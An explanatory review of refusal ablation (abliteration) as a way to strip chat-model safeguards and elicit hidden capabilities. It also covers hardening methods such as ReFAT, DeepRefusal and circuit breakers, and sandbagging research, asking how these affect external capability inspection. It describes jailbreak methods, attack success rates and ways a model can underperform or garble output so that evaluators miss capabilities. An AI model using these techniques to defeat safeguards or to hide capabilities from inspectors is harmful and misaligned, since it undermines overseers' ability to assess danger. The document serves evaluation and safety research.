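# Training models so refusal resists activation ablation, and what that means for external verification

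## Refusal, activation ablation and what an inspector wants to learn

Developers train chat models, like those behind ChatGPT, to turn down certain requests, such as for a nerve agent recipe or code to break into a hospital's network. Researchers call this behaviour refusal. People do get round refusal, and it then no longer prevents harm, so governments and outside testers also want to know what a model could do if it stopped refusing.

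Suppose a developer lets an inspector run a model and alter its activations, the numbers the model computes on the way from a question to an answer. The inspector asks a few hundred questions about dangerous biology, and the model refuses them all. These refusals show how the model behaves but not what it knows, because a model with expert knowledge of pathogens and a model with none can give the same refusal.

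The next step is elicitation, which means any attempt to bring out a capability that a model has but does not show. One form that takes little compute is activation ablation, in which the inspector removes the signal associated with refusal from the model's activations, then asks again. This has worked well on many chat models since 2024. Researchers have since developed training methods that make refusal survive ablation. They published these methods as protection against misuse, but the methods might also leave an inspector unable to tell whether a model has a hazardous capability.

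### Finding the refusal direction and removing it

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For every token it keeps a list of numbers, typically thousands of entries long. Each layer takes the list as input, adds the result of its computation to it, and passes the sum to the next layer. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The list is a vector in a space of thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern across the entries, and an activation (the list's values at a particular token and layer) can contain a lot of the pattern, a little, or none.

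Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the activation pattern that goes with refusal. They ran a model on a small set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, averaged the activations within each set at the same layer and text position, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. This estimate is called difference-in-means. Suppose the residual stream had only three entries, and the average was (3.5, 4.5, 1) for harmful instructions and (0.5, 0.5, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4, 0), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the unit vector r = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the refusal direction of this toy model. The third entry is zero because it was the same in both averages.

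In a real model, each combination of layer and token position gives a different candidate refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues chose the one that best suppressed refusal when removed and induced it when added, while changing the model's other behavior the least.

Activation ablation takes an activation h and subtracts whatever part of it lies along r:

h' = h − r(r·h)

The dot product r·h multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. When r is a unit vector, this measures how much of h lies along r. For h = (4, 3, 2), r·h = 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 + 0 × 2 = 4.8. Subtracting 4.8 × r = (2.88, 3.84, 0) from h gives h' = (1.12, −0.84, 2). Then r·h' = 0.672 − 0.672 = 0, so h' has no component along the refusal direction.

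The third entry is unchanged. In a real model, ablation likewise preserves everything at right angles to r, which makes the method attractive to an inspector. If a model's knowledge of chemistry lies mostly along other directions, ablation should remove the refusal and leave that knowledge intact. The inspector applies the formula at every layer and every token, since a later layer could otherwise write the signal back. Changing the model's weights so that no layer can write along r, a method called abliteration, has the same effect permanently.

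### The 2024 result

Arditi and colleagues tried this on 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without ablation, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. When the researchers ablated the direction, refusal rates dropped and the models wrote unsafe text. Adding the direction made the models refuse 100 harmless instructions. When asked for three physical benefits of yoga, for example, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues concluded that a single direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal in these models, though later evidence is mixed.

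The edit barely reduced general ability. On tests of broad knowledge, school science and arithmetic word problems, the scores of the largest model in each family changed by at most 1.5 points. But on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, all five models' scores fell, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues noted that its questions on conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation are close to the kinds of requests models refuse. This small loss matters more to an inspector than its size suggests, because it occurs near the subjects the inspector wants to measure.

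Another of their tests shows how easily an inspector could be misled. They ran edited models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a second public set, and reported the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful prompts that a judge says the model answered after the intervention. For Llama-2 70B, the rate was 4.4% with its default system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation) and 62.9% without it, although the weights were identical in both runs. The system prompt made little difference for Qwen 7B, whose rate was 79.2% with it and 74.8% without it.

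Arditi and colleagues called their work an existence proof and warned that it might not extend to larger or proprietary models. They also said they did not know what the direction means. It could represent something like "harm" or "danger", which then leads to refusal.

### Refusing, being unable and holding back

An outside inspector sees only that the model has not produced the answer. The model may have refused, lack the capability, or be sandbagging, which means performing below its true capability in a test without openly refusing.

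Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026), in *Willing but Unable*, separated the first two. They gave three sizes of one code-writing model 70 safe Python samples and asked each model to rewrite them with a SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker insert commands into a database. They then abliterated the models and asked again. Three code scanners checked the results, and two of the researchers reviewed everything a scanner flagged. Each cell below gives the result for the longer web applications first, then for the short snippets.

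| Model size | Refused, as released | Succeeded, as released | Succeeded, after abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0% / 6.7% | 31.7% / 50.0% | 25.0% / 48.0% |
| 7 billion | 73.3% / 4.7% | 21.7% / 94.0% | 90.0% / 89.3% |
| 14 billion | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 88.3% / 96.7% |

As released, the 14-billion model looked the least capable of the three. After abliteration it was the best on the snippets and level with the 7-billion model on the web applications. The smallest model had hardly refused before abliteration and gained nothing from it. In the middle row, the same request met refusal 73% of the time in web applications but only 5% in snippets, so an inspector who sampled only snippets would have called refusal a minor nuisance. This is a preliminary study of one model family and one kind of flaw, but the results are hard to explain unless refusal was hiding the 14-billion model's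 capability.

Sandbagging is harder to recognise than refusal, because a deliberately wrong answer looks like an ordinary wrong answer. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied it with password-locked models, which researchers train to show a capability only when the prompt contains a password. Researchers can use the password to confirm that an underperforming model still has the ability, but a real inspector has no password. Training a model not to refuse may not help either. When Taylor and colleagues did this, the hidden underperformance remained. They also warned that developers could cause sandbagging by mistake, if training that penalises only explicit refusals teaches a model to underperform quietly.

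*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) suggests a way to distinguish sandbagging from inability. The tester adds increasing amounts of noise to the model. A model at the limit of its ability should get steadily worse, but a sandbagging model often improves at first because the noise disrupts the sandbagging before it disrupts the skill.

### Three readings of a null result

If the inspector ablates the refusal direction and repeats the questions, but the capability still does not appear, this null result has three possible explanations: the capability is absent, refusal survived the ablation, or the ablation damaged the model.

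The 3-billion-parameter model in the table is a good example of a missing capability. After the edit, it refused almost nothing and still wrote valid code more than 93% of the time. Its failures looked like botched attempts, in which it either copied the safe code and added a comment or changed another part of the function and left the database query alone. An inspector with this kind of evidence can fairly say that the model cannot do the task, or at least cannot do it when asked that way.

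Refusal that survives ablation is easier to spot if the inspector reads the outputs, and it is common in recent models. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, removed the difference-in-means direction from older and newer releases of several open model families, within a fixed search budget, and counted how many of 972 harmful prompts each model still refused. Mistral-Small-3.2 refused 28.5%, a little less than its predecessor. Olmo-3.1-32B refused 68.3%, about twice as much as its predecessor. Gemma-4-31B refused 90.1%, against 89.3% before the edit, so the edit had failed. When Young edited the same Gemma model with a method that does not rely on a refusal direction, it refused only 0.6%, so the 90% figure reflects the first editing method more than the model. An automatic judge produced all these figures, and nobody has checked that judge against human readers on edited models.

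Refusal can survive ablation even if the developer didn't intend it to. In the Gemma and OLMo models, each layer rescales its components' output before adding it to the residual stream, and this rescaling can reintroduce part of the removed direction. Whether refusal survives also depends on how the inspector estimates the direction. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) ablated refusal directions in four reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. For an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, they scored compliance with previously refused prompts on a scale from 0 to 1. Compliance averaged 0.89 when they estimated the direction from the chain of thought and 0.29 when they estimated it from the end of the prompt.

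In the same experiments, ablation also damaged the models, which typically lost 5 to 30% of their original score on harmless reasoning benchmarks. Ablating the end-of-prompt direction left 39.9% of outputs from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, unfinished, compared with 2.4% without ablation. Some of the model's reasoning repeated in loops or turned into gibberish. Yamaguchi and colleagues scored unfinished outputs as zero, the same as refusals, which was sensible because they did not want to overstate how well the attack worked. An inspector who used the same scoring could not tell from the score whether a model still refuses or has broken.

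Damage can also be quieter than gibberish. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse mathematics, where right answers are easy to check, then bypassed the refusal and marked the results. They define the tax as the share of the original accuracy that goes missing:

tax = (B − J) / B

Here B is the model's accuracy before it learnt to refuse, and J is its accuracy on the questions it answers after the bypass. Llama 3.1 70B started at 93.9% on school mathematics. The most damaging method cut that by 91%, to about 8 right answers in 100. The model still wrote fluently, but its reasoning was faulty. Nikolić and colleagues tested rewritten prompts and further training, but not ablation. Some of their methods reduced accuracy by almost nothing, and how often a method got answers did not predict how good those answers were.

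In this formula, the inspector observes only J. If J is 8%, the model may have started at 8% and lost nothing, or started at 94% and lost nearly everything. Nikolić and colleagues could tell which because they had measured B beforehand, but for a hazardous subject, B is what the inspector is trying to find out.

Tests can also overestimate what a model is capable of. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that most earlier automatic judges gave high scores to responses that complied with the request but contained nothing useful. Attack success rate is therefore weak evidence of whether a model has a capability, whether the rate is high or low.

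An inspector can narrow down why an edited model scores low by checking the edit. Carleo and colleagues accepted an edited model only if it had nearly stopped refusing, its predictions on harmless text stayed close to the original's, and its completions still made sense. They point out that without such checks, a low score could reflect either a real limit on the model's capability or unnoticed damage from the edit. But passing one check can make it harder to pass another. When Young corrected a related edit for the rescaling in Gemma-4-31B, refusal fell by a further 19.9 percentage points, and average capability fell by 21.4. Removing more of the remaining refusal therefore made damage the more likely explanation for whatever the model still could not do.

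An inspector can run into all of these problems with a model that nobody has prepared against inspection. Hardened refusal, which a developer has trained or edited to persist when the refusal direction is removed, would add to them, whether the developer meant to thwart misusers or the inspector. Most of the 2026 evidence on such methods comes from preprints by the people who designed them, on models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. What a null result proves also depends on whether the inspector may retrain the model as well as alter its activations. Can a developer harden refusal so that the inspector gets a null result while the capability stays intact?

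## Refusal-feature adversarial training

One way to make refusal withstand ablation is to ablate the refusal direction during training and teach the model to refuse anyway. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues developed this method at Meta and described it in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (2024). They called it ReFAT, after "refusal feature", their name for the refusal direction. They wanted to protect models against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, and they chose ablation because they suspected that most jailbreaks work by suppressing the refusal direction.

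### How jailbreaks led to ablation

In ordinary adversarial training, a developer attacks a model, trains it to resist those attacks, and repeats. This requires a lot of compute because finding a single successful prompt can take thousands of runs of the model. If different attacks all change the activations in the same way, the developer can skip the search and make that change directly.

Yu and colleagues tested this idea on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, using 400 harmful requests and four attacks. GCG appends a string of odd-looking tokens found using the model's gradients. PAIR uses a second language model to reword the request until the attack succeeds. AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and HumanJailbreaks is a fixed set of human-written templates. For the attacks that worked, the researchers compared the model's activations with and without the attack. In all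 but the earliest layers, the attacks shifted activations, on average, opposite to the refusal direction, and the shift aligned much more closely with this direction than with a random one.

They then reran the successful attacks while holding the component along the refusal direction at its average for the original, undisguised requests. This disabled nearly all the attacks and lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, by less than one point. The result supports their explanation but doesn't prove it. Arditi and colleagues showed that adding the refusal direction makes models refuse even harmless requests, so restoring it might block an attack that worked in some other way. The measured shift makes this less likely.

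Yu and colleagues also claimed that ablation approximates the worst thing an attacker could do to the activations. Their evidence is that the refusal directions from the last few layers pushed models towards compliance more than nearly all of 99 random directions. This is an easy test to pass, because a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions usually has little to do with refusal.

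### How the training works

The ablation formula in the previous section sets the component along the refusal direction to zero. Yu and colleagues add a term that resets it to its harmless average:

h' = h − r(r·h) + m r

Here m is the average of r·h over a set of harmless prompts. In the earlier toy model, the average harmless activation was (0.5, 0.5, 1) and r was (0.6, 0.8, 0), so m = 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. Zeroing the component along r turned h = (4, 3, 2) into (1.12, −0.84, 2). Adding 0.7 × r = (0.42, 0.56, 0) gives (1.54, −0.28, 2), whose component along r is 0.7, the same as the harmless average.

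The extra term matters for Llama-3-8B, whose performance dropped significantly in early small experiments when the researchers zeroed the component. Harmless prompts in this model don't sit near zero along the refusal direction, so zeroing the component may give later layers activations unlike any they normally receive. It also doesn't necessarily stop the model from refusing. In Gemma 2B, harmless prompts sit closer to zero, which may be why Arditi and colleagues did not report the problem. Zeroing is therefore another way for an inspector to get a null result from a model that nobody has hardened.

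The training itself repeats a short cycle. Every few steps, the training program runs the current model on 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts and estimates the refusal direction afresh at each layer, since the activations change as the model learns. It then takes a batch of harmful requests paired with refusals. About half the time, it removes the refusal direction from the activations on the harmful prompts, and it always adjusts the weights to make the refusals more likely. The model also trains on harmless requests with helpful answers, where the program removes nothing. Averaged over the training data, the quantity to minimise is:

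L = −p log P(refusal | harmful prompt, direction removed) − (1 − p) log P(refusal | harmful prompt) − log P(helpful answer | harmless prompt)

The probability p of removing the direction is one half. The first term distinguishes ReFAT from ordinary refusal training. The last term stops the model from refusing everything.

Yu and colleagues left the harmless-average term out during training because it slowed training and improved results little. Their training formula subtracts the whole difference between the harmful and harmless averages. In the toy model, this moves the average harmful activation from (3.5, 4.5, 1) to (0.5, 0.5, 1), which is exactly the harmless average. That may be why the extra term added so little.

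After training, the model runs without ablation. When an inspector later ablates the refusal direction, the model has already learnt to refuse under that condition.

### What ReFAT achieved

Yu and colleagues tested the models on 400 harmful requests, half from HarmBench and half from AdvBench, a similar set. Each cell below gives the attack success rate in percent before and after ReFAT, averaged over three automatic judges.

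| Attack | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4 → 7.6 | 41.1 → 5.8 | 28.7 → 5.2 |
| GCG | 27.1 → 13.3 | 63.5 → 16.6 | 61.4 → 11.6 |
| PAIR | 29.9 → 11.5 | 69.7 → 21.8 | 38.4 → 8.8 |
| AutoDAN | 2.1 → 0.9 | 77.4 → 28.5 | 13.0 → 6.5 |
| HumanJailbreaks | 7.1 → 5.5 | 72.9 → 6.5 | 26.2 → 9.9 |
| Activation ablation | 53.3 → 10.4 | 85.6 → 21.1 | 92.8 → 18.8 |

After ReFAT, ablating the refusal direction in Llama-3-8B raised the attack success rate by less than three points compared with no attack. Training on the same data without removing the direction left the success rate under ablation at 50.8% for Llama and 70.0% for Mistral, so most of the protection for these two models came from removing the direction during training. For Gemma, ordinary refusal training alone cut the rate to 44.2%.

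Ablation still affected how the hardened Llama model wrote. It often opened in the chatty tone that the original model used before complying, then refused and explained why the request was harmful.

The training had little effect on general ability. MMLU scores changed by at most 0.7 points, and scores on MT-Bench, where a judge model rates conversations out of ten, fell by less than 0.3. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, Mistral's compliance dropped from 92.4% to 88.4%, while the other two models' rates hardly changed. None of the hardened models refused more than 6 of 5,700 MMLU questions.

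ReFAT also takes little compute. It needs 50% more forward passes (runs of the model) than ordinary fine-tuning and no extra backward passes, which compute how to change the weights. A developer with the compute to fine-tune a model can therefore harden it this way. Latent adversarial training, which searches for harmful changes to the activations, needs 11 times as many of both passes as ordinary fine-tuning. R2D2, which searches for attack prompts with GCG, needs 2,566 times as many forward passes. Yu and colleagues report that ReFAT takes about 1,700 times less compute than R2D2, which matches the ratio of forward passes alone. Counting both kinds of pass gives a ratio of roughly 1,000.

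These results need independent confirmation. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, left ReFAT out of their comparison of defences because it had no official code and they could not reliably reproduce its results. The original description of the ablation test also does not specify whether the researchers estimated the refusal direction on the hardened model or reused the original model's. This matters because an inspector can always re-estimate the direction on the hardened model. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, ablated a ReFAT-trained Llama-3-8B repeatedly, re-estimating the direction each time, and it eventually answered 60% of harmful prompts. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) introduces a related method, ART, which simulates abliteration during training.

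### Removing the direction at random

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a variant called DeepRefusal. It is also meant to fix a second weakness, that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. If an attacker supplies the start of a harmful answer, many models continue it. This attack, called prefilling, worked on 86.8% of harmful prompts for Llama-3-8B.

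DeepRefusal estimates one refusal direction in advance and keeps it fixed. During training, the program makes a random choice for each layer and another for each token in that layer, and removes the direction only where both choices come up positive:

h' = h − Q M r(r·h)

Q is 1 if the program selects the layer and 0 otherwise, and M is defined the same way for the token. Each is 1 with probability one half, so the program removes the direction from about a quarter of the layer and token combinations, in a different pattern each time. The model therefore has to refuse despite many different partial removals. Some training examples also begin with the opening of a harmful answer, and the model has to break off and refuse. The whole process took about 45 minutes on one GPU.

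Xie and colleagues ran two versions of the ablation test, one using a direction from before DeepRefusal training and the other using one they estimated on the hardened model. The cells give attack success rates in percent before and after training.

| Attack | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation, earlier direction | 92.5 → 0.4 | 90.4 → 0.0 | 94.8 → 0.0 | 78.9 → 1.3 |
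| Ablation, hardened model's own direction | 92.5 → 0.2 | 90.4 → 36.9 | not given | 78.9 → 0.0 |
| Prefilling | 86.8 → 0.4 | 30.1 → 0.0 | 95.8 → 0.2 | 17.5 → 0.0 |
| GCG | 24.0 → 2.0 | 34.0 → 6.0 | 82.0 → 8.0 | 46.0 → 0.0 |
| CodeAttack | 87.1 → 0.2 | 49.0 → 0.0 | 86.5 → 73.5 | 89.6 → 0.0 |

An inspector who reused the old direction on the hardened Llama-2 would have got no answers, but one who re-estimated it would have got answers to more than a third of the prompts. The hardened Mistral remained vulnerable to CodeAttack, which rephrases a request as a programming task and still worked on 73.5% of prompts.

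Coalson and Hong, who were promoting a competing method, got different results when they ablated DeepRefusal models. On Llama-3-8B, Xie and colleagues had reported a success rate of 0.2%, but Coalson and Hong measured 16.0% with the usual difference-in-means direction and 37.5% with a direction they found by optimisation. On Llama-2-7B, their rates were only 1.0% and 2.5%. The two groups disagree about which Llama model is more vulnerable, so neither set of figures is a reliable guide to how a hardened model will respond to ablation.

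DeepRefusal preserved general knowledge about as well as ReFAT did, lowering MMLU scores by at most 0.9 points. Conversational ability declined more than general knowledge did. Llama-3-8B's MT-Bench score fell from 6.89 to 5.94, and the other three models' scores also fell. Ordinary refusal training on the same data caused similar drops, so the random removal is probably not the main cause. Over-refusal, measured on 200 harmless prompts that sound risky, ranged from 8.5% for Mistral to 30.5% for Gemma.

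### Which parts of DeepRefusal matter

Xie and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time on Llama-3-8B. When they trained without the harmful openings, the model still resisted ablation completely, but prefilling worked 83.7% of the time. The two protections are therefore largely separate, so a model that withstands ablation may still answer if the inspector writes the first few words of its response.

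The choice of direction also made a big difference. When the researchers re-estimated it during training, as ReFAT does, ablation succeeded on 75.8% of prompts. They found that the re-estimated direction was unstable and often didn't control refusal at all. This result conflicts with ReFAT's reported 10.4% on the same base model, but it tests only one part of ReFAT within a different training method. The baselines also differed. Ablation succeeded on the untouched model 53.3% of the time in one paper and 92.5% in the other.

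When training removed the refusal direction with probability 0.3, ablation still worked on 73.5% of prompts, but at 0.5 it worked on only 3.3%. (The main results give 0.2% for this setting.) Raising the probability from 0.5 to 1 increased over-refusal from 28.5% to 49.5%. A developer who wants a usable product therefore has a reason not to harden refusal as far as possible.

### When training concentrates refusal

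Latent adversarial training looks for whatever small change to the activations makes the model behave worst, then trains the model to behave well despite it. It doesn't target the refusal direction specifically. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) reports that this training concentrated refusal in fewer directions and made ablation easier in Llama-2-7B, the only model studied, though one might expect it to do the opposite.

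One study took 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, computed the difference in activations for each pair, and used singular value decomposition to find the directions along which these differences varied most. In the original model, the top two directions accounted for about 54% of the variation. After latent adversarial training, the top two accounted for about 74%, so refusal had become more concentrated in them.

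Abbas and colleagues then ablated the models and counted how many of 520 harmful requests each still refused. When each model was ablated with its own refusal direction, the original refused 20.4% and the latent-trained model 16.9%. They concluded that the training had made the model more vulnerable, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap (16.9 to 23.9% and 13.7 to 20.1%), so the difference could be due to chance. Their evidence on transfer between models is stronger. When they ablated the original with the latent-trained model's direction, it refused 10.8% of requests, about half as many as with its own direction. Training meant to protect a model can thus produce a direction that removes refusal from related models more effectively.

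Three studies tested ablation on Llama-3-8B after latent adversarial training. Yu and colleagues found that it succeeded on 45.0% of prompts, Xie and colleagues found 91.0%, and Coalson and Hong found 51.5% when they ablated the difference-in-means direction. These results are hard to compare because the groups used different prompts and judges.

### What happens to the hazardous knowledge

ReFAT and DeepRefusal both train the decision to refuse, rewarding a refusal after a harmful request and a helpful answer after a harmless one. Neither method's objective has a term that rewards forgetting, so a model can satisfy it and keep everything it knows about pathogens or malware. The methods also don't depend on what counts as harmful, and Yu and colleagues warn that an operator could use such training to suppress any content it dislikes.

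Some of the failures suggest that harmful knowledge remains in the model. The Llama model trained with ReFAT resisted most GCG attacks, but Yu and colleagues show a prompt that got it to answer in Italian, apologise, and then supply code for getting past a web application's security checks. They attribute such failures to their use of plain English prompts to estimate the refusal direction. Llama-3-8B hardened with DeepRefusal did better with other languages, answering fewer than 1% of harmful requests in each of five languages, but these requests were translated and lacked GCG's optimised additions. Mistral's 73.5% under CodeAttack also suggests that harmful knowledge remained after DeepRefusal. But the judges in these tests scored whether an answer was harmful, and nobody reported checking whether the code or instructions would work.

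Scores for general ability cannot show whether the training weakened hazardous knowledge. *INSEP* (2026), which proposes another defence against abliteration, compares how earlier papers tested theirs. It lists MMLU, MT-Bench and XSTest for ReFAT, and MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics), MT-Bench and an over-refusal test for DeepRefusal, but no test of hazardous knowledge for either. A stable MMLU score shows that the training did little damage to broad knowledge, which the harmless examples help to preserve. Those examples do not protect detailed knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous, so the training could have weakened that knowledge by accident.

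To find out, a researcher would need to test the model on dangerous biology before hardening, then test it again afterwards using a method that gets past the refusal. The most obvious method is further training, but Xie and colleagues placed such attacks outside the scope of their work and did not try it. A developer has both versions of the model and could make the comparison, but neither team reported one.

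## Circuit breakers and representation rerouting

ReFAT and DeepRefusal protect a model by training it to refuse under more conditions. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to protect it after refusal has failed. Their main technique, representation rerouting, changes the activations (or representations) that lead to harmful text, so a model that has started a harmful answer breaks off or continues in gibberish.

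Refusal training rewards particular outputs. Zou and colleagues argue that this leaves the internal states behind harmful text intact, so an attacker who gets past the refusal can still reach them. Rerouting targets those states directly, so the developer doesn't need to know which attack will lead to them.

### How rerouting works

The training uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers, which the researchers generated with a language model that doesn't refuse. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous. For Llama-3-8B, the researchers added refusals to the retain set so the model would keep refusing as before.

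Llama-3 already refuses harmful requests, so its activations while reading one may be those that precede a refusal, not the ones the researchers wanted to change. To avoid this, they deleted some of the requests from the training data and kept the answers, so that the model processed harmful text as though it were already writing it.

At each step, the training program runs the original model and the new one on the same text and compares their activations at two layers. For harmful text, the quantity to minimise is:

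L_s = max(0, cos(h, h'))

Here h is the original model's activation and h' is the new model's. Their cosine is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The loss equals the cosine, except that negative cosines count as zero. Suppose the original activation is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5. Before training, the new activation is identical and the loss is 1. If training moves it to (4, 3, 0), the loss is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96. At (4, −3, 0), the dot product is 12 − 12 = 0, so the loss is zero. Turning it further, to (−3, −4, 0), makes the cosine −1, but the loss stays at zero.

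Ablation removes a single direction from an activation, whereas rerouting turns the whole activation to any direction orthogonal to its original one. The later layers learnt to work with the original activations, which is probably why the text becomes incoherent when they receive different ones.

For the retain set, the loss is the distance between the two activations, which keeps harmless processing where it was:

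L_r = ‖h − h'‖

The program adds the two losses with weights that change during training:

L = α(1 − t/2T) L_s + α(t/2T) L_r

T is the total number of steps, t is the current step and α sets the overall scale. Training starts with nearly all the weight on disrupting harmful text and gradually shifts weight to preserving harmless behaviour. The split is 75 to 25 halfway through and equal at the last step.

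The program leaves the original weights frozen and trains a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights that it adds to them. The adapter represents a change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-16 adapter, for example, has 131,072 entries, compared with about 16.8 million in the full matrix. Zou and colleagues chose this because it made training more stable and preserved ordinary behaviour better than changing the weights directly. Training took 150 steps, or 20 minutes on one GPU. Since the adapter contains the entire change, a developer who stores it separately can recover the original model by leaving it out, but an inspector who receives the combined weights can't recover it.

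### The original results

Zou and colleagues rerouted Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B and attacked them with harmful requests from HarmBench. The attacks included several from the previous section, translation into six languages, and TAP-T, which reuses prompts that an automated search found on another model. The embedding attack optimises the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's tokens, so its input need not correspond to real text. The steering attack pushes the model towards harmful output by adding a direction to its activations, and is the closest of these tests to an inspector's ablation. The table shows attack success rates in percent, with the last column for Cygnet, a version of Llama-3-8B that combines rerouting with other ways of controlling activations.

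| Attack | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 → 4.9 | 12.4 → 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Human-written templates | 77.4 → 6.8 | 8.3 → 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AutoDAN | 93.4 → 0.0 | 3.7 → 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TAP-T | 85.8 → 17.5 | 17.4 → 2.1 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 69.5 → 23.3 | 18.7 → 7.5 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 88.7 → 11.2 | 44.5 → 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Translation | 34.1 → 7.3 | 19.3 → 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 → 4.9 | 84.9 → 3.3 | 0.0 |
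| Embedding | 92.1 → 15.7 | 80.4 → 9.6 | 7.9 |
| Steering | 73.7 → 6.2 | 91.2 → 8.7 | 0.0 |
| Average | 76.7 → 9.8 | 38.1 → 3.8 | 0.8 |

The steering result suggests that rerouting does not depend on the refusal direction, though Muhamed and colleagues later got a circuit-broken Llama-3-8B to answer 75% of harmful prompts by ablating it repeatedly. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) raised the success rates of embedding attacks from 15.7% and 9.6% to 100%.

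Rerouting hardly changed general ability. Average scores on six standard benchmarks stayed at 65.4 for Mistral and fell from 68.8 to 68.3 for Llama-3. The largest drop on a single benchmark was 2.2 points, for Mistral on a test of everyday common sense. MT-Bench scores fell by less than 0.1. A Mistral model trained with R2D2 to resist GCG did so slightly better than the rerouted one, but TAP-T still worked on it 68.7% of the time. Its MT-Bench score was 6.0, compared with 7.6 for the original model.

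Zou and colleagues describe Cygnet as cutting harmful output by roughly two orders of magnitude (a factor of 100), but the averages in the table, 38.1% and 0.8%, differ by a factor of about 48. All of Cygnet's failures came from the embedding attack. Cygnet also scored higher than Llama-3-8B on general benchmarks (71.9 against 68.8), and Gray Swan AI's *Cygnet v1.0.0* advertises both its safety and its general performance. Several of the researchers worked at Gray Swan, so the company had an interest in these results. The results also don't show what rerouting achieves alone, because Cygnet combines it with other methods.

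The technique also worked outside chat. In a test of 100 harmful requests to a model that can call software functions, such as one for sending email, compliance fell from 58% to 8%. When the researchers forced the model to begin with a function call, compliance fell from 82% to 14%. But protection depended on the training data. When the researchers trained a separate model on each of six categories of harm, each model resisted its own category well and the others less reliably, depending on how similar they were to its training category.

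### What an inspector would see

An inspector who questions the rerouted Llama-3 model will mostly get refusals, because the training preserved them. If the inspector then ablates the refusal direction, the model may begin to answer and then produce gibberish partway through. Zou and colleagues show something similar without ablation. When they supplied the opening of a harmful answer with its key word disguised, Mistral started to continue it, then switched to what they call "meaningless outputs". Yamaguchi and colleagues found that ablation can also cause gibberish in an unhardened model, so the inspector could easily conclude that ablation had broken the rerouted model.

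As an example of how this affects a score, suppose a developer wants to keep a model from discussing bread. A test asks three models how to feed a sourdough starter. One has learnt to refuse, one has had its bread-related activations rerouted, and one never learnt about baking.

| Model | Answer | Refusal check | Answer key | Readability check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to refuse | "I can't help with questions about bread." | Refused | No answer | Readable |
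| Rerouted | "Mix equal parts flour and and the rise of of rise" | Did not refuse | Wrong | Garbled |
| Never learnt | "Add a spoonful of vinegar and freeze it overnight." | Did not refuse | Wrong | Readable |

If the inspector's report lists only refusals and correct answers, it records both of the last two models as having attempted the question and got it wrong. Only the first answer shows that the model is withholding something. A readability check distinguishes the other two only if they write out their answers. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a rerouted model can still name one, and it will be right about a quarter of the time if it picks at random.

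Researchers who build such defences have run into the same scoring problem. When Zou and colleagues measured over-refusal on 500 harmless requests, they searched the original models' answers for common refusal phrases. For the rerouted models, they added a measure of how improbable the text was, since garbled answers contain no such phrases. By this count, over-refusal rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3. *AnchorRep* (2026), which proposes another defence that alters activations, introduces a "benign garble rate", the share of harmless prompts that get garbled answers. Some versions of that defence reduced attack success to 0% but produced gibberish, which a search for refusal phrases missed.

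An inspector who does notice the gibberish still has to interpret it. A model that simply lacks knowledge usually writes readable mistakes, as Carleo and colleagues' smallest code-writing model did. A model damaged by ablation should also do worse on unrelated subjects. Gibberish confined to one sensitive subject therefore suggests that somebody trained the model to produce it, but doesn't show whether the model still has the knowledge. *BLADE* (2026) describes a method for making models forget chosen material, which also produces strings of non-words on the forgotten subject. It presents these strings as an honest sign that the knowledge is gone, and adds that a developer could easily replace them with "I don't know". Doing so would be kinder to users but would remove the inspector's clue.

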